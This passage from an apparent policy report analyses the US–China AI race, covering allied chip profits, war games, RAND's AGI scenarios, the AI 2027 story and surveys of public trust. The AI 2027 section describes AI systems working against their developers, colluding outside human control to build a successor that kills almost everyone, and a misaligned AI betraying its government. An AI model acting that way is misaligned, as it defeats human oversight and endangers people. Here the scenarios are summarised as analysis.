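For anyone who defines winning by market share, as Sacks did, profits at SK Hynix or ASML are a cost of making American products. They are also useful because they make it worthwhile for suppliers to expand. ASML already planned to raise its capacity by 30% for 2028 and is now looking for ways to add more. If its customers had pushed its prices too low to justify expanding, American companies would have fewer chips in 2028.

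Someone who wants an American monopoly has more reason to object. Allied profits strengthen companies that Washington can't replace and whose governments can refuse its requests. They can also fund competitors, as ASML's investment in Mistral does on a small scale. But these profits result from American dependence more than they cause it. The United States couldn't stop paying these companies until it made its own EUV machines and much more of its own memory.

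If "we" means the United States and its allies together, high profits at allied firms are part of the win. They are also probably the most reliable reason for those allies to stay. A government that gave up Chinese customers would find it easier to explain the decision to voters if it had gained American customers in return than if it had gained only a declaration about shared values.

Company accounts don't show which country's people gain, because they assign profit to the country where a company is headquartered. Foreign funds own shares in Nvidia, and American funds own shares in ASML and SK Hynix, so pensioners in one country may benefit from profits assigned to another.

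### Selling chips and selling access

The argument that foreign sales pay for the next generation of American AI is much more convincing for laboratories than for Nvidia. Last quarter, Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. At its average margin, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China brought in about $1.8 billion of gross profit, equal to 6% of what it returned to shareholders. Losing those sales would not force it to cut research.

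Nvidia's supporters have a better argument, which is that developers are loyal to the tools they know. That loyalty would matter even if Nvidia didn't need the money, but quarterly sales provide little evidence about it.

The opposing view is that a chip sold abroad gives its buyer computing power that American laboratories could have used. This matters more when chips are scarce. Fouquet says that ASML's leading customers expect demand for their products to exceed supply until at least 2028. During such a shortage, selling more chips to one country mostly means selling fewer to another, so an export drive would change who gets the computing power but add little to American revenue.

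Ownership of Nvidia's chips is already spreading beyond the largest cloud companies. Those companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products last quarter, 71% more than a year earlier, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. Some buyers in the second group are American, however, and the categories don't separate a cloud company in New Jersey from a state-backed one in Saudi Arabia, so the figures don't show how many of the chips are abroad.

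Selling access to models offers the United States a better balance of benefits and risks than selling chips. The laboratory keeps the weights and is likely to spend the revenue on a better model, though distillation remains a risk. But an ally that worries about being cut off has a good reason to buy chips instead. If it uses them to run Qwen, Nvidia makes a sale, but no American laboratory earns money towards its next model.

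## Exercises, scenarios and surveys

No government has yet had to respond to a rival's announcement that it has built AGI. To guess what would happen, researchers write stories about how the race might end, survey experts and the public, and ask officials to act out the crisis. These methods are good at showing which beliefs a decision depends on, but they don't reliably show how likely any outcome is.

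### War games about the race

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators had run 43 games by 2024. In their experience, races between the teams made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and developers' ability to keep hackers out mattered a lot. We can't tell from these observations how often theft or a coalition followed. Even an exact count would be weak evidence about the real odds, because the same designers' assumptions shaped all the games.

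TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Real American controls have never gone that far. They have provoked a reaction from Beijing, as in the game, but its strongest response so far has been to restrict mineral exports, a much milder step than war.

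The results also depend on how well players imitate the other side. After one such game, a participant thought the China team had been too timid and should have pushed for a deal early.

RAND's exercises had players act as advisers to the American president. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per session.

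The scenario closest to this report's subject is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

Players disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about what AGI would bring. Those who thought it would give its first owner an advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. This supports Mueller's point that leaders act on what they believe AI can do.

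Players also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a claim of AGI was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Estimates of today's lead vary widely, which suggests that such checks would be hard even without a crisis.

Two Moonshots assumes from the outset that China is sprinting towards AGI, which conflicts with Chan's reading of Chinese policy that Beijing mainly wants to put AI to use. The $200 billion is almost four times what Alibaba planned to invest over three years, but less than a third of what four American companies planned for 2026 alone. Because China appears only in the briefings, the exercise can't show whether an American sprint would make Beijing speed up or negotiate. None of the main takeaways concerns allies, although a Chinese project of that size would be much harder if they withheld chips and machines.

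Another gap is what Washington would do if it were losing the race. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Most discussion of sabotage is about possible attacks by China.

### Exercises on related crises

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, had members of two House committees play the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played China's government. Each side divided its tokens among ten targets, such as ports and logistics software, and needed three more tokens on a target than its opponent to win it. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the Americans spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast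 ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It later attacked the software that military contractors use to schedule cargo.

The rules probably favoured the attacker, because it could respond to the American defences. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, the attacker could put six on each of five targets and win half of them. The game doesn't appear to have varied which country had the better AI, so it can't show whether an American lead would have protected the ports. It does illustrate that China could gain something valuable in a war just by delaying American forces, without matching the best American models.

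RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, about a biological crisis that AI helped to cause, bears more directly on monopoly. According to a third-party summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), the exercise found that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and players preferred to invest in medical countermeasures and threat detection. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) also include monitoring AI's spread in their list of capabilities the government would need. If containment is infeasible, an American monopoly on such capabilities would not last. But a game that opens with a crisis caused by misuse of AI may push its players towards concluding that containment is infeasible.

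*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in three allied countries (Germany, the Netherlands and France), each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Because the exercises were about AI safety and cyber misuse, they don't show whether these governments would join an American coalition. A more useful test of that would have the Dutch players decide whether to stop servicing ASML's machines in China in return for rights in an American model.

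### RAND's American monopoly and its coalition

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) developed the eight scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* by reviewing the literature and interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The scenarios differ in whether one actor leads or several race closely, and in who gains power. Pavel and colleagues chose them for their impact rather than their likelihood, and assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. Their interviewees generally disliked describing the outcome as the United States simply winning or losing.

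The scenario closest to an American monopoly is "The New '90s", presumably named for the decade after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. In this scenario, the United States leads the development of AGI and gains power as a result. High costs make this kind of outcome more likely because few countries or companies can afford to compete. Export controls on chips can reduce the number further. Cheaper training would let more developers compete and make American restrictions less effective.

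Leading training runs keep getting more expensive, but Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score with far less compute, which looks more like a close race than a monopoly.

A single leader also might not be American. RAND's other three scenarios with a single leader are Chinese dominance, an "AGI coup" in which both countries lose power, and a war that halts development. If a policy succeeds in concentrating AGI in one place, it therefore matters more who controls the AGI, and whether anyone does.

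In the coalition scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, Japan and China all develop AGI. American and European regulators agree on common rules, and the allies restrict China's access to chips and data. China makes its own breakthroughs but can't make full use of them, so the American lead grows. Pavel and colleagues compare this to the internet. The United States developed it and shared it with allies first, gaining early benefits and a leading role in its governance, even though it later spread worldwide.

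The scenario requires several things to go right:

- The United States keeps its lead in research and talent.
- AGI earns enough money for private companies to keep investing.
- Attackers don't gain a large advantage over defenders.
- Allies cooperate on chips and open their markets to each other.
- Developers can make AGI reliable and keep it under control.
- Leading in AI actually brings power, so that a fast follower can't get most of the same benefits.

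Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the last of these is true. They suggest that a fast follower might do just as well, unless it lacks the compute to catch up.

"Cold War 2" starts from a similarly close race but ends worse for the United States. Both countries try to deny each other research and resources, but both still develop roughly equivalent AGI. The United States stays roughly level with China but loses its clear economic and military edge, and each side tries to lock other countries into its own technology. The main difference from the coalition scenario is whether denial works, which depends heavily on the allies that make chips and machines.

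The policy record fits parts of both scenarios. Allied controls on EUV machines have held since 2019, and Chinese companies are short of chips. But in the coalition scenario, China has AGI and lacks the means to use it widely, so the controls must limit how much AI China can run as well as what it can train. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's least in running models. The common transatlantic rules also look distant while European governments are lobbying against the MATCH Act.

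The scenario is also optimistic about allied laboratories. The G7 countries other than the United States have so little compute that it is hard to see several of them building AGI soon without American help. If they didn't, the coalition would be much like the one in the better of Anthropic's two scenarios, in which allies supply parts and buy access.

Pavel and colleagues also mention a possible outcome in which both the United States and China gain power over everyone else. They give it no scenario of its own because one of the two would usually gain more. For Japan or the Netherlands, however, the power both superpowers had gained might matter more than which one was slightly ahead.

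### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed story that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, treats theft as a greater danger than RAND's coalition scenario does. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up AI research. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and is falling behind until its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. By autumn the main Chinese project is only two months behind. Researchers at OpenBrain then find signs that their newest system is working against them, and the company and the US government must decide whether to slow down.

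The AI 2027 scenario has two endings. In the first, the United States keeps racing because China is so close. The American and Chinese AIs, neither of which is under human control, negotiate a peace agreement that lets them build a joint successor, which eventually kills almost everyone. In the second, the United States slows down and gives the fictional company OpenBrain most of its competitors' compute, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Researchers build an AI they can control. China's AI is still misaligned, and it makes a deal with the American side in exchange for resources in space.

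The merger makes the safer choice feasible because the added compute clearly gives the leading developer more time. By the earlier formula, if effective compute grows twelvefold a year and developers have equal access to methods, one with 20% of the world's compute would lead one with 12% by about two and a half months. With 50%, it would lead by almost seven months. Progress in the story becomes much faster than twelvefold a year, which would shorten both leads, but the Chinese project doesn't get all of China's compute, which would lengthen them.

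The second ending also requires researchers to solve the control problem within months. If they couldn't, the extra compute would produce a more powerful system that nobody controlled. The final bargain also depends on the Chinese AI betraying Beijing, which would be a strange basis for American policy.

Unlike in the story, China has stayed close without any publicly confirmed theft of an American frontier model. The American lead is also probably longer than the story's two months. If it is six to nine months, American companies have more time to slow down than OpenBrain had. The story is closer to reality on allies. OpenBrain and the White House keep the most advanced models secret from them, and the real suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 made no exception for allies either.

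### Expert forecasts of who will lead

Experts forecast when AGI will arrive much more often than they forecast where. In a survey published in January 2024, which Pavel and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047. That forecast is old by the field's standards, and it doesn't cover which country would get there first.

Most available estimates of the future US–China gap come from individual analysts who extend trends, such as scaling01's prediction that China would match Mythos Preview after 11 months. These can't replace a forecast from a large panel of forecasters with track records, and there seems to be no such forecast of the gap in 2028, the date Anthropic uses for its target.

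A good question would name a test and a date. For instance, forecasters could give the probability that by January 2029 a Chinese model will match the best American score of January 2028. They could answer twice, assuming first that allies keep their present controls and then that they tighten them. The difference would be a rough estimate of the effect they expect from tighter allied controls.

### Whom the public trusts

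A coalition would also need some public support in allied countries. The best comparison of public opinion is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* reports that in the median country, 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. More people distrusted the United States (48%) than trusted it, though distrust of China was higher, at 60%. A median counts every country equally, whatever its size, and doesn't show what any particular ally thinks.

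Large majorities in Germany and the Netherlands thought the EU could regulate AI, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. An American project might be easier to defend in those countries if the EU had a visible part in its safety rules. IT-Online reports that people on the political right, and Europeans who support right-wing populist parties, trusted the United States more, so an ally's willingness to cooperate could change after an election. In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China more than older adults did, which could become a problem for Washington if the younger group keeps that view as it ages.

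But Pew asked about regulation, not whether people want to use American AI or help build it. A German might think American rules are too weak and still prefer an American model to a Chinese one. The interviews also took place more than a year before the June 2026 suspension. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still used Pew's figures, so there may be little newer data that covers as many countries.

Governments have cooperated with Washington more than you might expect from these numbers, for instance on EUV machines and in Pax Silica. Most of this cooperation has had little effect that voters would notice. Joint development would cost billions of dollars and might make allied data centres targets, so public distrust could matter much more.

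A better survey would ask people about that choice directly. It could ask whether they would support paying for a share of an American system, then whether they would still support it if Washington could cut off their access at any time.
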